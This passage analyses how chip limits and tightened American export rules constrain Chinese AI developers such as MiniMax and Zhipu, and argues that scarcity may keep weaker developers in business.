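Chips are the most immediate limit. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that on 6 December MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint on building it. American rules that took effect on 19 November tightened this limit by further restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced computing. Faisal (2026) reports in *MiniMax Shares Soar 42% as Its M4 Model Runs on Huawei Chips* that the rules also narrowed the conditions under which foreign factories can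 make advanced Chinese-designed chips without an American licence.

A chip shortage doesn't necessarily lead to fewer developers, though. It makes training harder for all of them, but it also stops the leaders from serving every customer who wants their models. When Zhipu limited sales of its coding product in January, some of the programmers it turned away presumably went to its rivals. If chips became plentiful, the leaders could serve those customers too, and weaker developers might struggle to survive.
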